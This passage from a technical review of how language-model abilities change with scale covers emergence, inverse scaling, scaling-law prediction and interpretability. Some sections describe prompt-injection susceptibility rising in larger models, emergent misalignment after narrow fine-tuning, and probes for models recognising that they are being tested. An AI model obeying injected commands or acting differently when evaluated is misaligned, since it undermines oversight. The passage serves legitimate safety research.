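Increasing accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate on a ten-step task from 11% to 60%. If researchers counted wrong steps instead, they would see a steady decline.

Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one ten-step problem in 1,000. On a test with 100 problems, it has a 91% chance of solving none, in which case researchers would conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

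Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there depended on one of two metrics. The first gives credit only for an exact match, and the second only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. On a two-choice question, the second metric scores a model 0 if it gives the right answer a probability of 49%, and 1 if it gives it 51%. For LaMDA, the jumps in performance disappeared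 when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

### What the change of metric leaves unexplained

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. This held for accuracy and for two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability the models gave the correct answer. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but they cite other work that found sharp transitions in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during training.

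Some tasks are also impossible for a small model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Changing the metric would not let a shallower model solve it. This shows that real thresholds are possible, but the problem is artificial, and the jumps in performance on arithmetic or exam questions may have a different cause.

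A jump can matter even when the metric explains it. A user who needs all ten steps to succeed sees a model go from failing nine times in ten to succeeding more often than not. The jump also matters to a developer who wants to know when a model will be able to carry out a ten-step cyberattack. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is useful here because it suggests measuring the success rate of each step in small models. But the forecast depends on knowing the steps and on the errors being roughly independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not strictly true even of the digits in a sum.

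A metric that improves smoothly with scale doesn't always predict how larger models will perform on a task. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks in BIG-Bench. The loss fell with scale while accuracy was still at chance, so the small models were improving in ways that accuracy didn't measure. But the loss curve didn't show at what scale accuracy would start to rise.

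### When larger models follow the prompt against their training

A gradual improvement is easier to predict than a change of direction, where large models do the opposite of small ones. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) looked for such a change by putting examples with the wrong labels into the prompt. In one task, the model saw film reviews with all the "positive" and "negative" labels swapped, then had to label a new review. It could follow the examples or rely on the labels' usual meanings, which it had learned in training.

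Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, and the researchers scored the answers against the true labels. When the example labels are flipped, a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them falls well below 50%. Averaged over the tasks, the accuracy of small models changed little. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, compared with the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing every answer.

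PaLM provides the cleanest comparison because its three sizes share the same data and training procedure. With all labels flipped, accuracy fell as low as 31%. But size alone was not enough to push accuracy clearly below chance. It never fell that low in the versions of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, even with 540 billion parameters, or in GPT-3 with 175 billion.

In a second test, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so models had to work out from the examples what each one stood for. Smaller models lost much more accuracy than larger ones. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the one with 540 billion did much better.

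Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on newer open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. With eight flipped examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters fell from about 90% to 47% on one collection of film reviews, and from 92% to 48% on another. It no longer trusted the ordinary meaning of the labels, but it hadn't adopted the reversed meaning either. (Krishna Kumar's main argument relies on an "override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.)

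Small models don't reverse their answers in either the newer or the older results, but the two experiments aren't equivalent. Krishna Kumar's prompts contained at most eight examples, while the earlier study used 32 in a two-class task. Accuracy on the reviews was still falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight, so more examples might have pushed it further below chance.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

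Other tests found the opposite pattern, with larger models relying more on what they had learned in training. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, with size measured by the amount of computation used in training. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. A search like this will turn up some patterns that are due to chance, so they also tested the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the contestants couldn't use.

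In one winning task of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the prompt redefines π as 462 and models must give its first digit. In another, they must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to answer 3 and "fonder" instead of 4 and "heavy". McKenzie and colleagues think larger models' stronger expectations from their training text override the instruction.

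This seems to contradict the flipped-label experiment, where larger models were better at overriding such expectations. The number of examples may explain the difference. A flipped-label prompt contains many examples of the new rule, whereas the π prompt only states it. A larger model could both remember the usual answer more strongly and learn better from examples, and which effect prevails would depend on the prompt.

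McKenzie and colleagues attribute several other failures to a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. A question might ask what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as options. A small model that can't handle the format would guess and score 50%. A medium-sized model that knows beagles are dogs but overlooks the "not" in 80% of such questions would score 20%. A large model that overlooks it in only 10% would score 90%. Accuracy would fall and then rise with model size, even though the underlying knowledge and reading skills improved throughout.

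Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found many curves of this shape in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. They ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept getting worse on four and improved steadily on one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the four declining curves flat or U-shaped. But the recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

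A trend can also reverse for the worse. In the contest's prompt injection task, the prompt asks the model to repeat sentences and ignore any commands in them. Models improved up to about $10^{21}$ training operations, then got worse because they became better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have expected larger ones to be safer against this attack.

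### Which reversals remain in newer models

Leading models now do well on most of the contest tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three models scored above 98% on a logic task where accuracy had fallen from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as earlier models grew, and most were close to perfect on two others. On the task with altered quotations, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned at length before answering. Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning rather than model size, so their results show which tasks had become easy by 2025, but not how performance now changes with size. The nine tasks didn't include prompt injection.

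Newer studies have searched ordinary benchmarks for questions on which larger models do worse. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 open models that process both images and text. Within each of four model families, they compared every pair of sizes on every category with at least 20 questions. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly, and found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons.

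Chance alone could produce many of these cases. Only 133 were significant at the 5% level before any correction for the number of comparisons, and we would expect up to about 520 such results if both models in every pair were equally good. Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest differences. On jigsaw puzzles, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 44 questions that the 32-billion model got wrong, while the reverse happened on 11. A Molmo 2 model with 4 billion parameters also beat the 8-billion version on these puzzles, by 79.3% to 58.7%. But models in the same family can differ in their training data and image-processing component, so size may not be the cause.

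Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found something similar in 31 text models. On 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters scored an average of 28 percentage points higher than those with more than 70 billion. Hakim selected these problems because the small models did better on them, so the gap is weak evidence of how common or severe the effect is.

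Hakim then asked seven of the models to answer the 115 problems briefly. The larger models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the smaller models' fell by 3, and the larger models moved ahead on mathematics and science problems. Hakim concludes that long responses lead large models away from correct answers. But part of the gain may come from how the problems were chosen. Large models had failed them with the standard prompt, so almost any other prompt might have improved their scores. A second prompt of the same length would have been a useful comparison. Still, a ranking that changes when models are asked to be brief is weak evidence that larger models lack an ability.

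### From loss to ability

Pretraining loss follows regular scaling laws, so the most promising way to predict an ability is to measure how it depends on loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of this relationship. For 18 of them (39%), performance was close to linear in a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, performance was too noisy to predict, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse as loss fell, or improved suddenly.

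The 39% figure depends on how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On a set of common-sense questions, one group's models improved and then got worse, while the other's followed a smooth curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. Another task seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too similar. Some irregular curves therefore come from the experiments rather than the models, and better experiments might make more tasks predictable.

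*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same pretraining loss. This held across different model sizes, architectures, training settings and even tokenisers.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose every model trained on a certain data set scores 25% on a four-choice test until its loss falls to 2.2, and 60% once its loss reaches 2.0. Any two models with the same loss then have the same score, but the improvement can't be predicted from small models whose loss never gets below 2.3. A developer can choose between two architectures by picking the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, but to predict what the next model will be able to do, they need to know how scores change at losses lower than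 the small models reach.

Model size probably affects performance on rare tasks even when the loss is equal. When Huang and colleagues' comparison task appeared only once per batch, smaller models did worse on it than larger ones with the same general loss. Such a difference has almost no effect on pretraining loss. A batch contained about 4 million tokens, and going from guessing between two labels to predicting the right one with certainty reduces the loss by 0.69 nats per example. Learning the task completely would therefore lower the average loss by less than 0.0000002 nats. Standard benchmarks mostly test knowledge and skills that are much more common in the training data, so equal scores on them don't rule out differences on rare tasks.

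### Tuning small models properly

Some predictions fail because researchers haven't trained the small models well enough. Training depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the step size that developers choose in advance. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many random combinations of these settings. They fitted a scaling law to the best results from models with up to 34 million parameters, then tested it on the larger ones.

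With four combinations per model size, they found no scaling law. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. By comparison, the choice among six ways of counting parameters hardly mattered.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. The chance that at least one of $n$ random combinations is this good is $1-(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the share of good ones:

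| Combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

After a short search, the small model often looks worse than it is, while the larger one is usually near its best. Part of the apparent benefit of size would then come from easier tuning. An accurate law needs a longer search than the table suggests, because an error of 0.1 bits per character is large compared with the differences that researchers want to measure.

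Such a search is feasible at this scale. If data grow in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so training one model with a billion parameters takes about as much computation as training 1,000 models with 34 million, or 65,000 with 4 million.

Thorough tuning doesn't make distant forecasts reliable, however. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because the estimates of the irreducible error varied so much. The same problem affected their comparison of two transformer designs, which differ in where they rescale the activations. One design scaled better over the sizes they tested. When they extrapolated beyond that range, it kept its lead if they assumed both designs had the same irreducible error, but eventually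 lost it if they estimated the error separately for each.

The method also requires the training data to stay the same, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small and large models respond similarly to a change of data, which makes this requirement less of a problem, but their finding covers only average losses and models below a billion parameters.

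### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Safety researchers need to know whether a harmful behaviour found in small models will be stronger or weaker in large ones. One such behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. An open model with 32 billion parameters showed a weaker effect. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o, and the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the effect grows with size.

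Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 500 million parameters, using other narrow data such as bad medical advice. It appeared in three model families and at a range of sizes. Researchers can therefore study it in models small enough to retrain many times. But finding it at all these sizes doesn't establish whether it strengthens, weakens or stays the same as models grow.

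For a fair test, researchers would have to fine-tune models of several sizes from one family on the same examples. They would need to tune the training settings separately for each size, because a learning rate that suits a large model may barely change a small one or may damage it. They would also have to report how often the answers make sense, because a model that writes nonsense is neither aligned nor misaligned.

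The two main explanations of the benefits of size suggest different outcomes. If larger models have a stronger preference for simple solutions, they should be more likely to learn "behave badly", which is arguably a simpler rule than "write insecure code but otherwise behave well", and the effect should grow with size. If they mainly have more room to store exceptions, they should find it easier to keep the bad code separate from everything else, and the effect should shrink.

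## What interpretability has found about the effects of size

Researchers would have to look inside a larger model to check whether it has learned "behave badly" as a general rule. So far they have fully explained only much simpler abilities, mostly in small networks, but some of this work compares networks of different sizes.

### Adding with waves

The best-understood ability is modular addition. With modulus 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 8 − 7 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then worked out from its parameters and activations how it found the answers.

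The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a standard identity,

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the right answer. With modulus 7, $w = 2\pi k/7$, where the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. For 3 + 5, two frequencies give these scores:

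| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With modulus 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

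Interventions support this explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the last layer of neurons, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

### An algorithm that forms before test scores improve

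This network showed grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to track what happened before the jump. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, which shows how well the wave algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

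| Training epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | Building the wave algorithm |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Discarding the memorised answers |

The wave algorithm had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. Weight decay seems to drive the change from memorisation to this algorithm, because the algorithm needs smaller parameters. The networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. When they had enough training data, they generalised without a delay.

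Barez and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated such internal measures most completely in grokking, and that they usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had to know which five frequencies the network would end up using, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

Their experiment follows one network through training, but a similar delay between fitting the training examples and generalising can appear as networks grow. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97. After 400,000 steps, networks above a certain width fitted the training examples, but only even wider networks did well on new examples. Test loss rose and then fell with width, as in double descent. Davies and colleagues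 suggest that both extra width and extra training let a pattern that generalises well, but is slow to learn, overtake memorisation. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, also describe a competition between memorising and generalising circuits across model sizes.

Davies and colleagues measured only loss and accuracy. If someone repeated the experiment with addition and looked for waves at each width, they could find out whether the networks that fail contain part of an algorithm or none. The answer would also help explain why, in the OLMo experiments of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, only larger models grokked modular addition.

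### Does width change the algorithm?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds angles, as described above. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle and uses the direction of the resulting point.

With modulus 7, the average of 3 and 5 points towards 4. The sum 0 + 1 also equals 1, but the average of 0 and 1 points in exactly the opposite direction. A network using the Pizza algorithm therefore has to treat opposite directions as the same. It can do this with an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLUs, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs. The drawback is that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have an average close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. The two output scores differ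 by one factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

In one network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. That circle alone gave 33% accuracy, but three circles with different frequencies gave 91%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

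Zhong and colleagues then varied the network's width from 32 to 512 and the strength of its attention from constant (so that the network simply adds its inputs) to normal. Strong attention favoured the Clock algorithm and weak attention the Pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to use the Clock algorithm, so at some intermediate strengths a narrow network used the Clock algorithm and a wide one the Pizza algorithm, although both were always right. Zhong and colleagues think extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention.

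The finding about width is less general than it first appears, because the two algorithms don't cover every network. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, the inputs to the first layer's neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They also found hardly any difference when they compared hundreds of newly trained networks, but all of these had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the comparison can't show the effect of width. Zhong and colleagues' measurements did change with width, but this may be a difference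 of degree within a single algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the solutions have in common. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the one on which the frequencies agree. They proved that $m$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough for modulus $n$ if

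$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of success and $\delta$ is the required lead as a fraction of the highest possible score. Six frequencies give a 90% chance of a 10% lead for modulus 113, and eight are enough for a modulus ten times larger.

The number of frequencies a network needs therefore depends on the task but hardly grows as the task gets larger. However, one-layer networks without learned embeddings use every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113. Adding a second layer sharply reduces the number, so here a larger network finds a solution with fewer parts, as the simplicity view predicts. But adding a learned embedding to a one-layer network has the same effect, so the cause may be the architecture rather than the number of parameters.

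### Storing examples or features

Another toy network shows what memorisation can look like inside a model. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compress 10,000 features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature was active in about one example in 1,000. With unlimited data, such a network stores a few features in superposition, as evenly spaced directions, and does not store the rest.

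With little data, the feature directions looked disordered, but the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one corner for each example. The network had stored whole examples the way it would otherwise store features. This works because two examples rarely share an active feature, so they interfere with each other very little. With several thousand examples, the polygon of examples disappeared and five features formed a pentagon.

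To measure the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated what share of a dimension each item has to itself. If $h_i$ is the item's position in the two-dimensional layer and $\hat h_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the share is

$$D_i = \frac{\|h_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}.$$

When $T$ examples form a regular polygon, each has a dimensionality of $2/T$. In small data sets, the examples had this dimensionality and the features had dimensionalities near zero. In large data sets, five features had large dimensionalities and almost everything else was near zero.

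Test loss peaked between the two regimes, although none of the training data were wrong. When Henighan and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions, they found regions where more data increased the loss and others where a larger network did. These results suggest that the peak in double descent marks a change from storing examples to storing features. However, the polygons appeared in networks with two dimensions as the data set grew, so there is weaker evidence that the same internal change happens as networks grow.

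In a follow-up published with the paper, independent researcher Adam Jermyn found that networks switched to storing features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data. Changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and the network stored it in place of one of the five features. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that repeated text displaces useful knowledge in language models in a similar way. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to real models.

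### Attention heads that form earlier in larger models

Language models contain few mechanisms that researchers can recognise at every size. One is the previous-token head, the first of the two attention heads in the circuit that continues repeated sequences.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for these heads in Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained from different random starting points. At 16 stages of training, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token, then tracked the highest share in each model.

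At every size, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. They appeared slightly earlier in larger models, strengthened faster and peaked higher. These differences were small, and a single curve based on training time alone explained 95% of the variation across all sizes and versions. The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent, even between versions of the same size.

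Part of the effect may come from the number of heads. The smallest model has 24 and the largest has 384, so the largest model's highest score is picked from 16 times as many heads. Comparing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads would help rule this out. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use them to predict the next token. The finding is consistent with larger models learning the same thing somewhat faster and better, but it provides no evidence that they learn something different.

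### Which training data produce a head

If the same head forms in models of several sizes, the same training data may be the cause. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They modified an influence function to estimate how a training example affects the strength of one attention head, rather than the model's answer, using only that head's parameters. They applied it to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of training in which the heads form.

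Chen and colleagues then retrained the models after removing or repeating up to 10% of the examples. Removing the most influential examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little or no effect. These results support influence scores more strongly than Luo and colleagues' retraining experiments, in which changing the weights of high-scoring examples often had little effect.

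Training examples full of repetition, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters, had the most influence on the heads that continue repeated sequences. These examples mainly affected when the heads developed. In most cases the heads eventually became about equally strong whether or not Chen and colleagues altered the training data, and they still developed when the team ignored 95% of the examples during a critical stretch of training.

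To test whether the same patterns affect models of different sizes, researchers used a language model to describe the structure of the smallest model's influential examples and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the head scores at every size, by 10% to 16%. In the 160-million model, it raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on that model's own influential examples raised it only to 0.521.

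Chen and colleagues conclude that the same patterns drive the heads at every size they tested. Khaddaj and colleagues also found that small and large models respond similarly to a change of data. But text chosen only because it was repetitive might have worked as well, and large and small models are unlikely to rely on different data for a head that copies repeated sequences.

### Do larger models know more about being tested?

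Safety researchers particularly want to know how evaluation awareness changes with size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this awareness in the activations of open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. To build a probe, they took 203 pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracted the average activation for the ordinary-use prompts from the average for the test prompts. They then checked how well the probe separated 400 other prompts into tests and ordinary requests.

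Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the distance from 0.5 grows with model size as a power law, and suggest using this to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models.

The evidence for such a power law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues give neither an exponent nor a measure of how well the curve fits. A probe's score can never be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail as models grow. The largest Gemma 3 model doesn't follow the trend. Neither do the Qwen models, which they left out because they suspected that the training data had contained test questions. They also used the best layer of each model, which favours models with more layers. With 400 prompts, a useless probe's score would typically differ from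 0.5 by about 0.03, and the best score from many layers would differ by more.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and included Qwen, after two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test.

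| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
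| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |

The probe's success both rises and falls as Qwen models get larger, and falls steadily as Gemma models get larger. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters whose own answers were no better than chance. These results rule out a universal power law relating the probe's success to model size.

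Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between test prompts and ordinary requests more abstractly, which would make it available in earlier layers. For at least one model, there is probably a simpler explanation. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 is the first layer, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. At that point the model has not yet combined information from different words. The probe can therefore only be detecting which words the prompts contain, and the two sets of prompts evidently use different words. To show that a model recognises a test, researchers would need to match the prompts' wording, change the supposed feature and see whether the model behaves differently.

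### Whether larger models become more alike

If larger models converge on the same internal representations, findings about one model are more likely to hold for others. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts this convergence for larger models trained on more data. Simon and colleagues count shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain. Trott found a modest sign of convergence in Pythia, where previous-token heads developed more similarly across larger models than across smaller ones.

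Whether two models look alike can depend on the measure of similarity. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations for the same $n$ inputs, after subtracting each neuron's average. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation. But if both consist of unrelated random numbers, with $d$ neurons in each model, it is about $d/(n+d)$ instead of zero. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models would score 0.17 at a width of 200 and 0.80 at a width of 4,000.

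Another measure finds the ten inputs that each model represents as most similar to a given input, and counts how many appear in both lists. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 1% at any width. Width could therefore explain part of a rise in CKA with model size, but not a rise in shared neighbours. Real activations vary along fewer directions than a layer has neurons, so width usually inflates CKA less than in this example, but the inflation still favours the hypothesis. Researchers can correct for it by shuffling one model's inputs and subtracting the similarity that remains.

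### A design for studying size from inside

A better study would make predictions about a larger model before anyone trained it. Researchers could train models with 20 million, 70 million, 250 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 80 billion tokens in the same order, with three random starting points per size. The training text would include modular addition problems at a fixed frequency, with half of the number pairs held back for testing. The 15 runs would take about 1.3% of the computation needed to train one compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters.

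The researchers would start with the three smallest sizes. In each model they would look for wave features, remove them, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Before training the 1-billion-parameter model, they would predict whether it will learn to add, at about which step, and how far its accuracy will fall without its wave features. A second team would use only the smaller models' test scores to predict whether and when it will learn. After the model was trained and the forecasts compared, both teams would repeat the exercise for 4 billion parameters.

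Suppose the 250-million model is at chance on the held-back pairs, but a few frequencies in its activations already give better answers on their own. The first team would expect the next model to succeed, while the second would have no reason to. But a model that hasn't learned the task has no final set of frequencies to look up, so the first team would have to decide in advance how to choose them. If the second team's forecasts were just as accurate, the first team's internal measurements might still explain how the model adds, but they would not help predict the effect of size.

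Researchers have already carried out most of the steps separately:

| Step | Who has done it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sizes trained on the same data, with several random starts | Trott | 14 million to 410 million parameters |
| Look for the same feature at every size | Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues | 4 million to 4 billion, two artificial tasks |
| Alter the feature and measure the effect | Nanda and colleagues; Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues | A one-layer network; a language model that had learned the comparison task |
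| Change the training data and retrain | Chen and colleagues | 14 million to 160 million |
| Record predictions before training the next size | None of these studies | – |

Chen and colleagues came closest to the last step when they used a 14-million-parameter model to choose extra data for a 160-million-parameter one. But the public Pythia models had already shown when the heads form at that size, so the experiment tested whether the extra data would make them form earlier, not whether a small model can be used to predict what a larger one will learn.

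## Whether interpretability methods keep working as models grow

In the study proposed above, researchers would look for waves in the activations because earlier work on modular addition found them there. For most abilities of a large model, however, nobody knows in advance what to look for. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

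Whether interpretability methods keep working as models grow depends on whether one measures clarity, coverage or labour. Clarity is how well a person can tell what a single feature or neuron responds to, coverage is how much of the model's computation an explanation accounts for, and labour is how much work the explanation takes. Clarity and coverage can move in opposite directions. For example, a small model might have 100,000 clear features and 100,000 muddled ones, while a larger model has a million clear ones and ten million muddled ones. The larger model has more features that a person can understand, but they make up only about 9% of its features, compared with 50% in the small model.

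### How sparse autoencoders scale

A standard sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise both its error in reconstructing the activations and the total strength of the active dictionary entries. If an entry should have strength $a$ and no other entry is active, training minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the strength the autoencoder gives the entry and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on strength. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the penalty always makes the entry too weak.

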